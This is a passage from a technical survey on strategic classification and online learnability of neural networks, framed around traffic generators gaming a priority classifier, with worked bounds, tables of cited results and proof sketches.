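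With α = 1, a curvature of 4 becomes 0.8, because an accepted disc of radius 0.25 grows to 1.25. A curvature of −0.5 becomes −1, because a refused disc of radius 2 shrinks to 1. Any part of the boundary with a curvature below −1 vanishes, because it would belong to a refused disc of radius less than 1, and every generator inside such a disc can leave it. Manipulation therefore flattens the outward bulges of the accepted region, whose resulting curvature cannot exceed 1/α, and sharpens the dents. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld had expected it to smooth the boundary everywhere.

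The moving-window network from the previous section refuses only the flows in a window of width 0.1. If all generators want priority and can move by a little over 0.05, every generator in the window can leave it, and the network accepts everyone. If the sign of the score is reversed, the network accepts only flows inside the window, and generators that can move by 0.1 can enter it from anywhere in a range 0.3 wide.

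### Classifiers that no network can produce

A universal approximator is a class of models that can come as close as one likes to any reasonable function. Large neural networks are the best-known example. Suppose an operator wants priority to go to the flows whose true features lie in a certain ball of radius 0.9α, and to no others. No classifier achieves this:

1. If any flow ends up with priority, its generator must be able to reach some point p that the classifier accepts.
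2. Every other generator within α of p can reach p as well, so all flows in the ball of radius α around p get priority.
3. That ball does not fit inside a ball of radius 0.9α, so some flow outside the target gets priority too.

The only alternative is to accept nobody, which also misses the target. A larger network does not help, because the argument does not depend on how the classifier computes its labels. A network also cannot come arbitrarily close to the target. With two features, the unwanted area is at least 0.19πα², or 23% of the target's area. Universal approximation therefore fails once generators respond.

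For the same reason, an effective classifier cannot have narrow accepted strips or outward corners between flat pieces of boundary. A ReLU network's boundary consists of flat pieces, so its effective classifier generally has rounded corners, which the network itself cannot produce.

How much accuracy this costs depends on the data. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld construct a bad case in which flows sit at the whole numbers on a line and are alternately deserving and undeserving. Without manipulation, a wavy enough classifier separates them perfectly. With it, every accepted interval is at least 2α long and contains almost as many undeserving flows as deserving ones. Accuracy is then at most

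0.5 + 1/⌊2α + 1⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. The ceiling is 0.83 for α = 1 and 0.55 for α = 10. It is not quite tight. At α = 1, the best an operator can do is accept three neighbouring flows, two of them deserving, and refuse the fourth, for an accuracy of 0.75.

In another example, each deserving flow has an undeserving one very close on either side. Any point the deserving generator can reach is also within reach of at least one undeserving neighbour. So no classifier can do better than refusing everyone, which is right two thirds of the time.

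### Manipulation and the amount of data needed

Manipulation also affects how many samples a learner needs. The usual measure is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of samples that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. Classifiers that accept everything above a threshold have VC dimension 1, because none of them accepts the lower of two samples and rejects the higher. Linear classifiers with d features have VC dimension d + 1. When samples are drawn independently from one distribution, a class is learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite.

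For linear classifiers, *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) proves that the effective classifiers still have VC dimension at most d + 1 if all generators measure the cost of a change by the same norm. If each true feature vector can have its own cost function, the VC dimension can be infinite even with two features.

For non-linear classes, Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld find that generators' responses can either raise or lower the VC dimension. It falls, for example, for the class of classifiers that refuse small discs around any chosen set of grid points and accept everything else. Before generators respond, this class has infinite VC dimension because it can label infinitely many grid points in any way. But if the discs are smaller than α, every generator escapes them and every classifier in the class ends up accepting everyone. The VC dimension then falls to 0, and the class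 becomes learnable only because all its classifiers give the same result.

The VC dimension can increase when, for example, each classifier accepts only the points in one tiny ball and no two balls overlap. At most one classifier accepts any given sample, so the VC dimension is 1 before manipulation. Manipulation enlarges the balls until they overlap, which can raise the VC dimension to roughly the number of features.

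For most neural networks with finite VC dimension, manipulation cannot lower that dimension. Dividing the first layer's weights by ten gives a network that assigns the same labels when every feature is ten times as large. One can therefore take a set of samples that the networks can label in every possible way and scale it up, reducing the first-layer weights to match, until every rejected sample is more than α from the acceptance region and no generator changes its sample. This argument requires features that can be arbitrarily large, but some features, such as packet lengths, are bounded.

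Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld found no learnable class that manipulation made unlearnable, and conjectured that none exists when a norm determines the cost. Filmus, Moran and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability*, disproved this with a class on the real line. Their construction hides information in the decimal places. For two samples at 4/3 and 7/3 and a reach of 1/3, it uses four classifiers, which accept the following points and refuse all others:

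| Accepted points | Sample at 4/3 after manipulation | Sample at 7/3 after manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| none | refused | refused |
| 1.1 | accepted | refused |
| 2.01 | refused | accepted |
| 1.11 and 2.11 | accepted | accepted |

No two of these classifiers accept the same point, so the VC dimension is 1. After manipulation, they label the two samples in all four possible ways. The pattern extends to any number of samples. A class that combines such patterns has VC dimension 1 without manipulation, but infinite VC dimension whenever the reach is above zero.

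No one would deploy such classifiers. Filmus and colleagues prove that ordinary networks with a fixed architecture and ReLU, sigmoid or tanh units remain learnable under manipulation for the usual distance measures. The proof requires a finite formula, built from arithmetic, comparisons and exponentials, that describes both the classifier and the points a generator can reach.

For polynomial formulas, which can describe ReLU networks and Euclidean distance, the VC dimension is at most a constant times k²l log D, where k is the number of weights, l the number of features and D a measure of the formula's size. With 1,000 weights and 100 features, k²l is 100 million, so the theorem shows learnability in principle but gives no useful sample size. It also assumes random samples, whereas an online adversary can choose their order.

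### Whether a curved boundary is still worth having

In the first of two experiments on synthetic data, Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld drew random polynomial classifiers of degree 1 to 10 on two features between −100 and 100. They then looked for the lowest degree of polynomial that fitted the effective boundary well. The degree hardly changed when the reach was small, but it rose with a larger reach because collisions left sharp cusps that polynomials fit badly. At the largest reaches, up to 40, high-degree classifiers became simpler because most of their boundary no longer had an effect.

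The second experiment measured the best accuracy that any classifier could achieve under manipulation. Each dataset had 25 points from each of two round Gaussian clouds. An unrestricted classifier can fit all 50 points when there is no manipulation, but under manipulation the best accuracy fell as the clouds moved closer together, and it fell further for a larger reach. But when the clouds overlapped heavily, the unrestricted classifier still did much better than the best linear one, and Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld conclude that non-linearity still improves accuracy.

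Their data give little support to that conclusion. For two equally common Gaussian clouds of the same round shape, the most accurate classifier on new samples is linear. If the centres coincide, no classifier does better than chance. The unrestricted classifier's advantage must therefore have come from fitting the particular 50 points.

A better argument for networks is that some data can only be classified correctly with a curved or broken boundary, with or without manipulation. The two-unit network from the first section gave priority to very short and very long packets, with x < −1 or x > 1. Suppose the true value of x is between −0.5 and 0.5 for undeserving flows, and either at most −1.5 or at least 1.5 for deserving ones. If generators can change x by up to 0.4, no undeserving flow can reach the boundary, so the network makes no mistakes. If short, medium and long packets were equally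 common, a linear classifier would be right at most two thirds of the time.

The network's advantage shrinks once the reach is 1 or more, because an undeserving flow at 0.5 can then move to 1.5 and look like an honest one. But if deserving senders also adapt, the operator can still separate the groups by moving both boundaries outwards.

### Computing a best response to a network

So far, generators have found their best response easily. A formula gives the best response to a linear classifier, but no such formula exists for a neural network. The nearest accepted point may lie in any direction, and finding it is itself a non-convex problem.

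Perdomo and colleagues (2020) used an older approximation that replaces the label with the score. The generator takes gradient steps to increase the score minus the cost of the change, as in Li and colleagues' game. Geary, Gao and Gouk (2026) point out in *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* that a generator that cares only about the label would behave differently.

Suppose the labels are −1 and 1, so that priority is worth 2 to the generator, and the cost is half the squared distance. The generator is then willing to move by anything less than 2. Let there be one feature x, with score wx and the boundary at 0. A generator that climbs the score always moves by w, which can be wrong in two ways:

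- With w = 0.5, a flow at −1 stops at −0.5 and the classifier still refuses it, although it could have reached the boundary at a cost of 0.5.
- With w = 3, a flow at −0.1 ends up at 2.9. This costs 4.5, more than priority is worth, when a move of 0.1 would have been enough.

Geary and colleagues instead treat the response as a constrained problem. The generator looks for the cheapest features z that the classifier accepts:

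minimise c(x, z) subject to h(z) ≥ γ and c(x, z) < 2,

where c is the cost, h the network's score and γ a small positive margin. To solve this with gradients, they turn the two conditions into penalties with adjustable weights μ₁ and μ₂, which gives the Lagrangian

L = c(x, z) − μ₁(h(z) − γ) + μ₂(c(x, z) − 2).

The algorithm moves z to reduce L. At the same time it raises each μ while its condition fails and lowers it, though never below zero, while the condition holds. (The 2026 paper prints a plus before μ₁, which would drive z away from acceptance. An earlier workshop version, Geary, Gao and Gouk (2025), *Computing Strategic Responses to Non-Linear Classifiers*, has the correct sign.)

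Fixing μ₁ at 1 and μ₂ at 0 gives the older response. The newer method in effect finds the right μ₁ for each flow. In the example, if γ is negligible, μ₁ settles at 2 for the first flow and at 1/30 for the second, and both flows stop at the boundary.

Geary and colleagues found that the Lagrangian response matched the exact one on a simple dataset with a linear classifier. On a neural network, the Lagrangian method may find only a local optimum. They state that the method is exact when the score and the cost are both convex in the features, but convexity of the score is not enough. With the convex score z² − 1, a flow at 0.1 has local optima at both 1 and −1, and only 1 is the best response.

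### Why the count of manipulated flows is a lower bound

After computing a response, Geary and colleagues check that the classifier accepts it and that it costs less than 2. If either check fails, they leave the flow unchanged. Every flow they count as gamed could therefore have changed its label at an acceptable cost. But the search may have missed successful changes to other flows, so the count is only a lower bound on the classifier's vulnerability.

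These checks also make it possible to compare two methods when the true best response is unknown. Each method finds a subset of the flows that could game the classifier, so the one that finds more is closer to finding them all.

Geary and colleagues ran the comparison on nine datasets of tabular records, such as loan applications and customer data. The networks had two hidden layers of 128 ReLU units and were trained without accounting for manipulation. On Give Me Some Credit, a dataset of borrowers, the older response succeeded in gaming the network for 4.97% of points and the Lagrangian response for 20.85%. An operator who relied on the older test would have thought that one applicant in twenty could game the network, when at least one in five could. On the mobile c36 dataset, the figures were 0% and 28.75%. The older response had the higher success rate only on the Employee dataset, with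 17.29% against 15.57%.

The newer method probably misses many points too. Geary and colleagues set the cost of manipulation so that about half the points in each dataset could game a linear classifier. On the linear models they tested, the Lagrangian response succeeded for only 0.3% to 38% of points. If the calibration carried over to those models, the method missed between about a quarter and nearly all of the vulnerable points, depending on the dataset. An upper bound on vulnerability requires a certificate, which is a proof that no change within a stated distance alters the decision.

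Real generators may also fall short of the best response. *Non-linear Welfare-Aware Strategic Learning* (Xie and Zhang) models people who know a non-linear decision rule only near their own features.

### Training a network on the responses

A change in the weights θ affects the loss in two ways. It changes how the network scores the features x̂ that a generator sends, and it changes which features the generator sends. The full gradient of the loss ℓ is therefore

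dℓ/dθ = ∂ℓ/∂θ + (∂ℓ/∂x̂)(∂x̂/∂θ).

The first term is the direct part, which treats the received features as fixed, as ROLC-NC does. The second is the indirect part, which ROLC-C includes.

For a network, Geary and colleagues obtain the indirect part from the implicit function theorem. The solution of the constrained problem satisfies a set of equations, which require, for instance, that the slope of L in z is zero and that z lies exactly on the edge of acceptance. After a small change in the weights, the new response must satisfy the same equations, which determines how far z moves. Geary and colleagues solve the resulting linear system approximately to save time.

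With an exact solution, a generator that has to move would stop where its score equals γ, whatever the weights are. Small changes in the weights would then leave its score and loss unchanged, so the indirect part of the gradient would cancel the direct part. The paper does not discuss this odd consequence.

In the earlier threshold example, the undeserving generator matches the threshold exactly, as long as the threshold is between 0.4 and 0.6. The direct slope of its hinge loss is −1, which suggests that a higher threshold would help, but the indirect slope is +1 because the generator moves with the threshold. The full gradient is therefore zero, which correctly shows that a slightly higher threshold achieves nothing but does not show that a threshold above 0.6 would stop the flow. Exact training would thus learn only from flows that do not move when the threshold changes. Any benefit of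 the full gradient must come from giving those flows more influence, or from the approximations.

Geary and colleagues compared four ways of training the same network. The table gives accuracy in per cent on manipulated test data. A point counts as gamed if either response method succeeds.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Direct part, older response | Direct part, Lagrangian response | Full gradient |
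|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Customer Churn | 80.75 | 67.55 | 81.30 | 85.50 |
| Default of credit card | 81.55 | 81.32 | 82.23 | 82.53 |
| Employee | 74.87 | 76.58 | 76.80 | 76.91 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 61.20 | 56.42 | 60.81 | 64.19 |
| Houses | 93.31 | 93.19 | 95.13 | 96.00 |
| HR Analytics | 78.84 | 80.25 | 78.71 | 78.21 |
| mobile c36 | 62.18 | 63.60 | 85.96 | 64.46 |
| Statlog | 71.00 | 68.00 | 69.50 | 71.00 |
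| Water Quality | 60.11 | 57.56 | 58.29 | 62.30 |

The full gradient does best on six of the nine datasets, ties with ordinary training on one and is behind on two. On three of the six (bank churn, Give Me Some Credit and Houses), its 95% confidence interval lies entirely above the runner-up's. These intervals reflect the size of the test set but not the variation between training runs. On mobile c36, the full gradient is 21.5 points behind training with the direct part alone. Training against the older response does worse than ordinary training on six of the nine datasets, so anticipating the wrong manipulation can be worse than ignoring manipulation.

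The measured accuracies also depend on how well the two methods simulate generators. Missing a manipulation by an undeserving generator makes the accuracy too high, while missing one by a deserving generator that would otherwise be refused makes it too low.

The 2025 version compares networks with linear classifiers on Give Me Some Credit. On unaltered data, the best network reached 73.59% and the best linear model 59.00%. Under the Lagrangian response, the best network reached 54.33% and the best linear model 50.34%, so the networks' lead shrank from 14.6 percentage points to 4.0. Accepting everyone appears to give about 50% on this test set.

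The network that did best under manipulation classified only 62.49% of the unaltered data correctly. Geary and colleagues warn that robust training can force deserving people to manipulate their features to avoid a refusal. On a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents, their robust network classified all the deserving points correctly after they had moved, but it classified unmoved points poorly. Honest generators never move in Li and colleagues' game, so an operator using such a network would wrongly refuse their flows.

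## Whether neural networks are learnable online with unlimited computing

A learner that could instantly find the best network for any set of data might still fail, because if a class of networks can fit almost any pattern of labels, an adversary can contradict one prediction after another. Online learnability theory is about how long the adversary can continue doing this.

In this theory, the learner sees the features, predicts a label and then receives the true one. It may combine the predictions of many networks from the class instead of playing a single one. The generator that followed the moving window is then harmless, because the learner can ignore the window and accept every flow. A deterministic learner's rule also fixes a label for every feature vector, so it amounts to a model chosen before the features arrive. If such a learner's guarantee holds for every sequence of features,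 it also holds against a clairvoyant generator.

### The Littlestone dimension

A single neuron with one feature x labels a flow priority when x ≥ θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The adversary does not fix θ in advance. It sends x = 0.5 and declares whichever label the learner did not predict. If that label is ordinary, then θ > 0.5 and the adversary sends 0.75 next. If it is priority, then θ ≤ 0.5 and the adversary sends 0.25. Each new flow is at the midpoint of the range where θ can still lie, so both labels remain possible and the learner is wrong in every round, even though some threshold always fits all the labels so far. Larger networks can imitate this neuron, so the same adversary also defeats learners of those networks.

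The adversary's plan is a tree in which each node holds a sample and has one branch for each of the two labels. A class shatters the tree if, for every path from the root to a leaf, some model in the class gives all the labels along that path. The Littlestone dimension d, described earlier as a number of mistakes, is formally the depth of the deepest tree that the class shatters, or infinity if the class shatters arbitrarily deep trees. An adversary can force d mistakes by always taking the branch that contradicts the learner.

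Littlestone proved in 1988 that the best deterministic learner makes at most d mistakes against any adversary, as *Littlestone Dimension and Its Dual* (2026) recounts. His algorithm keeps every model that fits the data so far. When a sample arrives, it groups these models by the label they give and predicts the label of the group with the larger dimension. The two groups cannot both have dimension d, since joining their trees under the new sample would give a shattered tree of depth d + 1. Every mistake therefore lowers the dimension of the remaining models by at least one.

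If no model fits all the data, a randomised learner can keep its expected regret to order √(dT). A deterministic learner can't, but it can limit its mistakes to roughly twice the best model's. *Mistake-bounded online learning with operation caps* (Geneson, Li and Tang, 2025) cites a bound of 2η plus terms of order d and √(dη), where η is the number of samples the best model gets wrong. If the best network misclassified 5% of flows and d was finite, an operator whose model was fully visible could expect an error rate of about 10% over a long run.

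### Counting the networks

On a real computer d is always finite, because weights have limited precision. A network with 1,000 32-bit weights has at most 2³²⁰⁰⁰ settings. The halving algorithm predicts the label that most of the remaining settings give, so each mistake eliminates at least half of them. If some setting fits all the data, the algorithm makes at most 32,000 mistakes. That is nearly a third of the 100,000 rounds in Li and colleagues' experiments, and the bound grows in proportion to the number of weights.

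A margin gives a much better bound for the single neuron. Suppose every sample lies at least 0.01 from the true threshold, and the learner always guesses the middle of the range where the threshold could be. Each mistake at least halves this range. Because of the margin, the range can never become shorter than 0.01, so the learner makes at most 6 mistakes.

### Margins in the first layer

Daniely, Mehalel and Mossel (2025), in *Online Learning of Neural Networks*, extend this idea to networks of any size. They assume that some target network labels every sample correctly and that all feature vectors have length at most 1. Each unit outputs 1 or −1, depending on the sign of its weighted sum. The results carry over to other units that output these values whenever the sum is beyond the margin. ReLU units don't meet this condition because their output keeps growing with the sum.

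The first-layer margin γ is the smallest distance between any sample and the boundary of any neuron in the target's first layer. The number of mistakes depends on a packing number, which is the largest number of points that fit in the unit ball so that every two of them can be separated by a flat boundary at least γ away from all the points. Daniely and colleagues prove that some learner makes at most the packing number divided by γ² mistakes on any target network, up to constants and logarithms. They also construct networks for which every deterministic learner makes at least on the order of the packing number of mistakes.

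The upper bound has a geometric proof:

1. The boundaries of the first-layer neurons cut the space into regions, and the network gives the same label to everything in a region.
2. Take one sample from each region that contains any. The boundary of some neuron separates any two of these samples and stays at least γ away from all of them. The number of occupied regions is therefore at most the packing number.
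3. Fewer neurons than that are enough to tell apart the regions with different labels.
4. A perceptron can learn a neuron with at most 1/γ² mistakes if it receives that neuron's correct outputs. After that, the learner needs at most one mistake per region to learn its label.

Step 4 is difficult because the learner receives only the label of the whole network. It therefore tries every possible list of rounds in which each perceptron might have needed correcting. Each combination of lists defines an "expert", and the learner follows a weighted vote of the experts. The vote makes at most three times as many mistakes as the best expert, plus a term that grows with the logarithm of the number of experts. With γ = 0.5, ten relevant neurons and 1,000 rounds, there are about 10¹⁰⁰ experts.

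The packing number is often enormous too. Suppose a flow has 100 features, each either 0.1 or −0.1, and each of 100 first-layer neurons detects the sign of one feature, so the margin is 0.1. The later layers can assign any labels to the 2¹⁰⁰ sign patterns, so an adversary that sends a new pattern each round can contradict every prediction for 2¹⁰⁰ rounds. This requires a very wide network, with roughly one second-layer neuron for each accepted pattern, and limiting the network's size would restore the counting bound. In general, the packing number for d features is at most (1.5/γ)ᵈ. It is at least d even for a margin of 0.5, so a margin in the first layer alone never gives a bound independent of the number of features.

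### Two ways to avoid the exponential growth

The bound improves if the target's labels depend on only k combinations of the features, even if the learner does not know which ones. The number of features in the bound is then replaced by k, because neurons that respond to other combinations are not needed to predict the labels. Up to constants and logarithms, the learner makes at most (1.5/γ)ᵏ⁺² mistakes, which is about 759,000 for γ = 0.1 and k = 3. If all 100 features were relevant, k would be 100 and the bound would be about 10¹²⁰.

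Alternatively, if every neuron in every layer has a margin of γ, Daniely and colleagues get a bound of 1/γ⁴ᴸ⁺² for two classes and L hidden layers, again up to constants and logarithms. For L = 3, this is 16,384 when γ = 0.5 and 10¹⁴ when γ = 0.1. The proof relies on random sampling. A neuron's output depends on whether a weighted sum over the layer below exceeds a threshold. If the sum is never close to the threshold, a random sample of about 1/γ⁴ neurons from that layer gives the same result. Repeating this from the output down to the first layer leaves about 1/γ⁴ᴸ first-layer neurons to learn. Nobody knows whether the exponential dependence on depth is necessary.

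This assumption excludes the example with 100 signs. A second-layer neuron that recognises one sign pattern has to distinguish it from patterns that differ in a single sign, which limits its margin to 0.01. A network can have a large margin if its later layers take broad majority votes, but not if they detect exact combinations.

Both bounds assume that the learner knows the margin. If it does not, Daniely and colleagues' method raises the bound to its fourth power, which would increase it from 16,384 to about 7 × 10¹⁶. If some labels disagree with the target network, a randomised learner can still achieve an expected regret of order √(MT) over T rounds, where M is the mistake bound for perfect labels. With M = 16,384 and T = 100,000, √(MT) is about 40,500, or 0.40 a round.

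### Regret bounds for networks with bounded weights

Li and colleagues asked whether a neural network could have a guarantee similar to that of their linear classifier. If computing time does not matter and external regret is the goal, the answer was already yes. According to Daniely and colleagues, results that Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari published in 2015 imply a regret bound of order

√(T log d) · Bᴼ⁽ᴸ⁾

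for networks with d features and L layers in which the absolute weights into any neuron add up to at most B. The exponent O(L) is some fixed multiple of L. ReLU units qualify, because their output never changes faster than their input. The loss has to be convex in the network's score, as the hinge loss is, but not in its weights.

This is compatible with the failure of gradient descent and every other deterministic method that plays a single setting of the weights. When the loss is convex in the score, a learner can benefit from averaging the scores of many networks, by Jensen's inequality. In the earlier example with one ReLU unit, no single weight gave the right output of 1 for both inputs, but a learner that isn't restricted to a single weight can output 1 for both.

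The factor Bᴼ⁽ᴸ⁾ makes the bound weak for realistic runs. Even if the exponent were only L, a network with B = 10, three layers and 100 features would have a regret bound above one per round for about the first 4.6 million rounds.

The proof also provides no usable algorithm. It treats all T rounds as one game, whose value is the regret the adversary can force if both sides play perfectly. By the minimax theorem, this value stays the same if the adversary announces the probabilities of its next move before the learner predicts in each round, and reversing the order in this way makes the value easier to bound. The bound measures how well the best network in the class can match random labels on inputs that may depend on earlier labels. If the bound is small, a good strategy for the learner must exist, but the proof doesn't construct one. To find its next prediction directly, the learner would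 have to work out the value of the game after every possible continuation. With ten possible feature vectors and two labels, the next 20 rounds alone have about 10²⁶ continuations.

### Competing only with robust networks

The adversary defeats a threshold learner by sending samples ever closer to the threshold. In *Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification*, Montasser, Shetty and Zhivotovskiy (2025) remove this advantage by changing the comparator, without restricting the data. In their main benchmark, a comparator counts as right in a round only if it gives the true label to every point within a distance γ of the sample. Even an accurate network therefore counts as wrong on samples that lie within γ of its decision boundary. The learner only has to label the samples correctly, not the points around them.

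The proof idea is to cover the space of features with N balls of radius γ and treat each sample as if it were the centre of its ball. Whenever a comparator counts as right on the sample, it is also right on the centre. The learner therefore only needs to consider the different ways in which the class can label the N centres. If the class has VC dimension v, there are at most (eN/v)ᵛ of them. A weighted vote over these labellings gives an expected regret of at most

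√(T · v · log(eN/v)).

Thresholds between 0 and 1 have VC dimension 1, and 50 balls cover the range when γ = 0.01. After 100,000 rounds the bound is about 700, or 0.007 per round, even though the thresholds have infinite Littlestone dimension.

For feature vectors of length at most 1, the logarithm of N is at most d·log(1 + 2/γ). A network with a VC dimension of 10,000, 100 features and γ = 0.1 would need about 3 million rounds before the bound fell below one mistake a round, and 300 million before it fell to 0.1. Montasser and colleagues prove a matching lower bound, so the dependence on both the VC dimension and the number of features is unavoidable in general. As the margin γ shrinks, the upper bound grows only with the logarithm of 1/γ, whereas Daniely and colleagues' bounds grow as a power of 1/γ.

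Two other benchmarks work similarly. One counts a comparator as correct if it gives the true label to clearly more than half of the randomly perturbed copies of the sample. The other requires the comparator's score to exceed γ in the right direction, and assumes a limit on how fast scores can change with the features. The regret also depends on this limit only through its logarithm. In a deep network, the layers' limits multiply, so their logarithms add, and depth increases the regret much less than in the bound with Bᴼ⁽ᴸ⁾.

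### Littlestone dimensions for manipulated features

None of these results describes where the features come from. Ashkezari (2026), in *Robust Online Learning*, and Ahmadi, Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Strategic Littlestone Dimension*, build the manipulation into the game. They make different assumptions about it:

| | Ashkezari | Ahmadi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary knows in advance | the label the learner would give to any features | the same |
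| Purpose of manipulation | to cause a mistake | to get accepted |
| Learner receives afterwards | true features and true label | true label only |
| Comparator counts as right if | it withstands every allowed change | it is right on the responses to it |

In Ashkezari's game, the adversary shows the learner altered features z. After the learner predicts a label, the adversary reveals the true label and true features x. It can choose both freely, as long as z is an allowed alteration of x. Each node of the corresponding tree holds two possible true samples, one for each label, that could both be altered to the same z. A path counts only if some classifier gives the right label to every allowed alteration of every true sample along it. The depth L of the deepest such tree is the adversarial Littlestone dimension. It equals the number of mistakes the best deterministic learner makes in the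 worst case when some classifier withstands all the manipulation. If no classifier does, a randomised learner has an expected regret of order √(LT), up to a factor of √(log T).

When the classifier is a threshold, this definition shows that a margin in the true data may not be enough for online learning. Suppose the adversary can change x by up to r. It sends z, then reveals either an ordinary flow with true feature z − r or a priority flow with true feature z + r. The ordinary flow requires a threshold above z and the priority flow requires a threshold of at most z, so the adversary can again keep halving the range of possible thresholds forever. L is therefore infinite, even though every true sample is at least r from the threshold.

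The game of Ahmadi and colleagues is closer to Li and colleagues', since the generators are self-interested and the learner sees only the features they send. The possible manipulations again form a graph. If a generator can reach features that the classifier accepts, it sends those. Otherwise, it sends its true features. The learner therefore gets more information from wrongly refusing a flow than from wrongly accepting one. A wrongly refused flow was sent with its true features, whereas the true features of a wrongly accepted flow could be any from which the generator could have reached the features it sent.

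Each node of the strategic tree has one branch for a wrong refusal and one for every altered vector that the learner might wrongly accept. After a wrong acceptance, a classifier remains a candidate if it would have refused at least one of the possible true samples. The maximum depth of such a tree is the strategic Littlestone dimension, which Ahmadi and colleagues prove equals the best deterministic mistake bound. This result is a guarantee about Stackelberg regret.

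Manipulation can lower this dimension. If every generator can imitate every other, a classifier effectively accepts either everyone or no one, and the learner makes at most one mistake before finding out which is right. But if generators can change a continuous feature only by a limited amount, the dimension for thresholds on that feature is still infinite, because the binary search still works.

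Neither paper computes its dimension for a neural network, but counting the possible weight settings gives an upper bound on the dimension in Ashkezari's game, because two branches of a node always require different classifiers. A network with 1,000 weights of 32 bits each therefore has an adversarial dimension of at most 32,000.

*Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* shows that the halving algorithm has no such guarantee in the strategic game. Suppose each of three classifiers accepts a different packet size and refuses all others. A deserving flow has a fourth size but could switch to any of the three. Each classifier would be right if the operator deployed it, because the flow would adapt and get priority. But the majority vote of the three refuses every size, so the flow cannot get priority. The algorithm eliminates none of the classifiers after this mistake, so it repeats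 the mistake forever.

An improved version of halving makes at most the order of Δ·ln|H| mistakes, where |H| is the number of classifiers and Δ, as before, the largest number of neighbours in the graph. If each of 100 features can move one step up or down, Δ is about 10⁴⁷. Randomness removes this factor. If the adversary fixes the order of the generators in advance, a randomised learner can achieve an expected Stackelberg regret of order

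T^(2/3) · (ln|H|)^(1/3),

even though each generator sees the classifier that the learner has drawn before responding to it. For the network with 1,000 weights, this is about 60,500 after 100,000 rounds, or 0.6 a round. After 22 million rounds it is 0.1 a round. With unlimited computing, a network of fixed size and precision can therefore have sublinear Stackelberg regret against clairvoyant generators, as long as whoever decides which generator comes next cannot see the random draw. Drawing the classifier before the generator responds is essential. If generators respond only to the probabilities, the worst-case regret grows in proportion to T.

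### Whether manipulation destroys the margin

The mistake bounds for networks assume a margin in the features that the learner receives. Suppose the true features have a first-layer margin of γ, and generators can change them by a distance of at most r. If r is less than γ, no altered sample crosses the boundary of any first-layer neuron in the target network, so the target gives it the same label as the original, and the margin is still at least γ − r. Provided the altered features stay in the unit ball, Daniely and colleagues' theorem then applies with a margin of γ − r. For k = 3 and γ = 0.1, an r of 0.05 halves the margin and raises the mistake bound from about 759,000 to about 24 million. If r is γ or more, a sample can end up on or beyond a boundary, and the theorem no longer applies.

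The benchmark of Montasser and colleagues can account for manipulation in the same way. If a comparator gives the right label everywhere within r + γ of a flow's true features, it is also right everywhere within γ of the altered features the learner receives, because those are at most r from the true ones. The learner's expected number of mistakes is then at most the number of rounds in which the comparator is not right everywhere within r + γ, plus the regret bound for γ. A comparator that meets this condition would also have been right in use, since it gives the right label for any features a generator could have sent. The threshold example lacked the extra margin γ, because its true samples were only r from the threshold.

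The weighted vote is randomised, so it works only if the generator cannot see the learner's random draw. If one comparator passes the stricter test in every round, the learner can instead apply the halving algorithm to the labellings of the centres. Halving is deterministic, so it works even against a clairvoyant generator. It failed in the example with three packet sizes because each classifier there depended on the deserving flow adapting, whereas a comparator with enough margin is right whether or not the flow adapts.

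For linear classifiers, a learner can sometimes handle much more manipulation than this. The earlier strategic perceptron does so by moving suspicious samples back before learning from them. *Mistake, Manipulation and Margin Guarantees in Online Strategic Classification* gives a condition under which the corrected samples are separable. For flows drawn at random, one of its algorithms converges to the linear classifier with the largest margin on the true features, even though it receives only the altered ones.

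That classifier can also remove the reason to manipulate. In one of the paper's examples, the deserving samples are at (−1, 1), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, 1), the undeserving ones are at (−1, −1) and (1, −1), and generators can move their samples by up to 0.5. A classifier that accepts every sample whose second feature is at least 0.5 accepts the deserving samples unaltered, and the undeserving ones cannot reach the boundary. A tilted classifier with weights (1, 2), shifted to allow for the same reach, also labels every sample correctly, but the generator of the sample at (−1, 1) has to alter its features to get it accepted.

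To make the correction, the learner must know how far and in which direction a sample may have moved. A neural network's boundary is curved, so the direction varies, and the same generator may be able to reach several stretches of the boundary. No comparable method is known for neural networks, so their margin has to exceed the generators' reach from the start. Nobody has measured whether the true features of network traffic have such a margin.

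## Random perturbation with an optimisation oracle

The regret bound for networks with bounded weights proves that a good learner exists but does not construct one. Follow the perturbed leader (FTPL) is a concrete algorithm for the same problem. It relies on an optimisation oracle, which here only has to return a near-best model. In each round t, the learner does the following:

1. It draws a random vector r with one entry for each weight. The entries are independent and positive, and follow an exponential distribution with mean m.
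2. It asks the oracle for the weights w that minimise the total past loss minus r·w.
3. It plays these weights, and then observes the loss function ℓₜ of that round.

The random linear term r·w perturbs the total loss. Without it, the algorithm would be follow-the-leader, which can fail even on convex losses.

### How a tilt steadies the choice

The single ReLU unit from the earlier example should always output 1. Suppose its weight can only be 1 or −1. The weight 1 has a loss of 1 whenever the adversary sends x = −1, and the weight −1 has a loss of 1 whenever it sends x = 1. After p flows with x = 1 and q flows with x = −1, the tilted totals are q − r for the weight 1 and p + r for the weight −1. The learner therefore plays the weight 1 when q − p is at most 2r.

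Follow the leader, with r = 0, switches as soon as q exceeds p. An adversary can alternate the two inputs around that point and make it lose every round. FTPL with m = 300 switches at a random point instead. One more flow changes q − p by 1, which changes the learner's choice only if 2r falls in one particular interval of length 1. The probability of that is at most 1/600. But the learner reacts late, and if the adversary only sends x = −1, it plays the wrong weight about 600 times on average.

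The regret proof balances these two effects. The version below, which follows the argument of Agarwal and colleagues, is for a single weight with a range of D and losses whose slope never exceeds G. It assumes that the adversary fixes all the losses in advance. The learner's expected loss is then the same whether it draws a new r every round or keeps one throughout, so the proof uses a single r.

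1. Compare the learner with a hypothetical one that knows each loss a round early. In round t, the hypothetical learner plays wₜ₊₁, the weight that the real learner will play in the next round.
2. Without the tilt, the hypothetical learner would do at least as well as any fixed weight. The tilt can worsen its total loss by at most rD, which is mD on average.
3. In each round, the real learner loses at most G|wₜ − wₜ₊₁| more than the hypothetical one.
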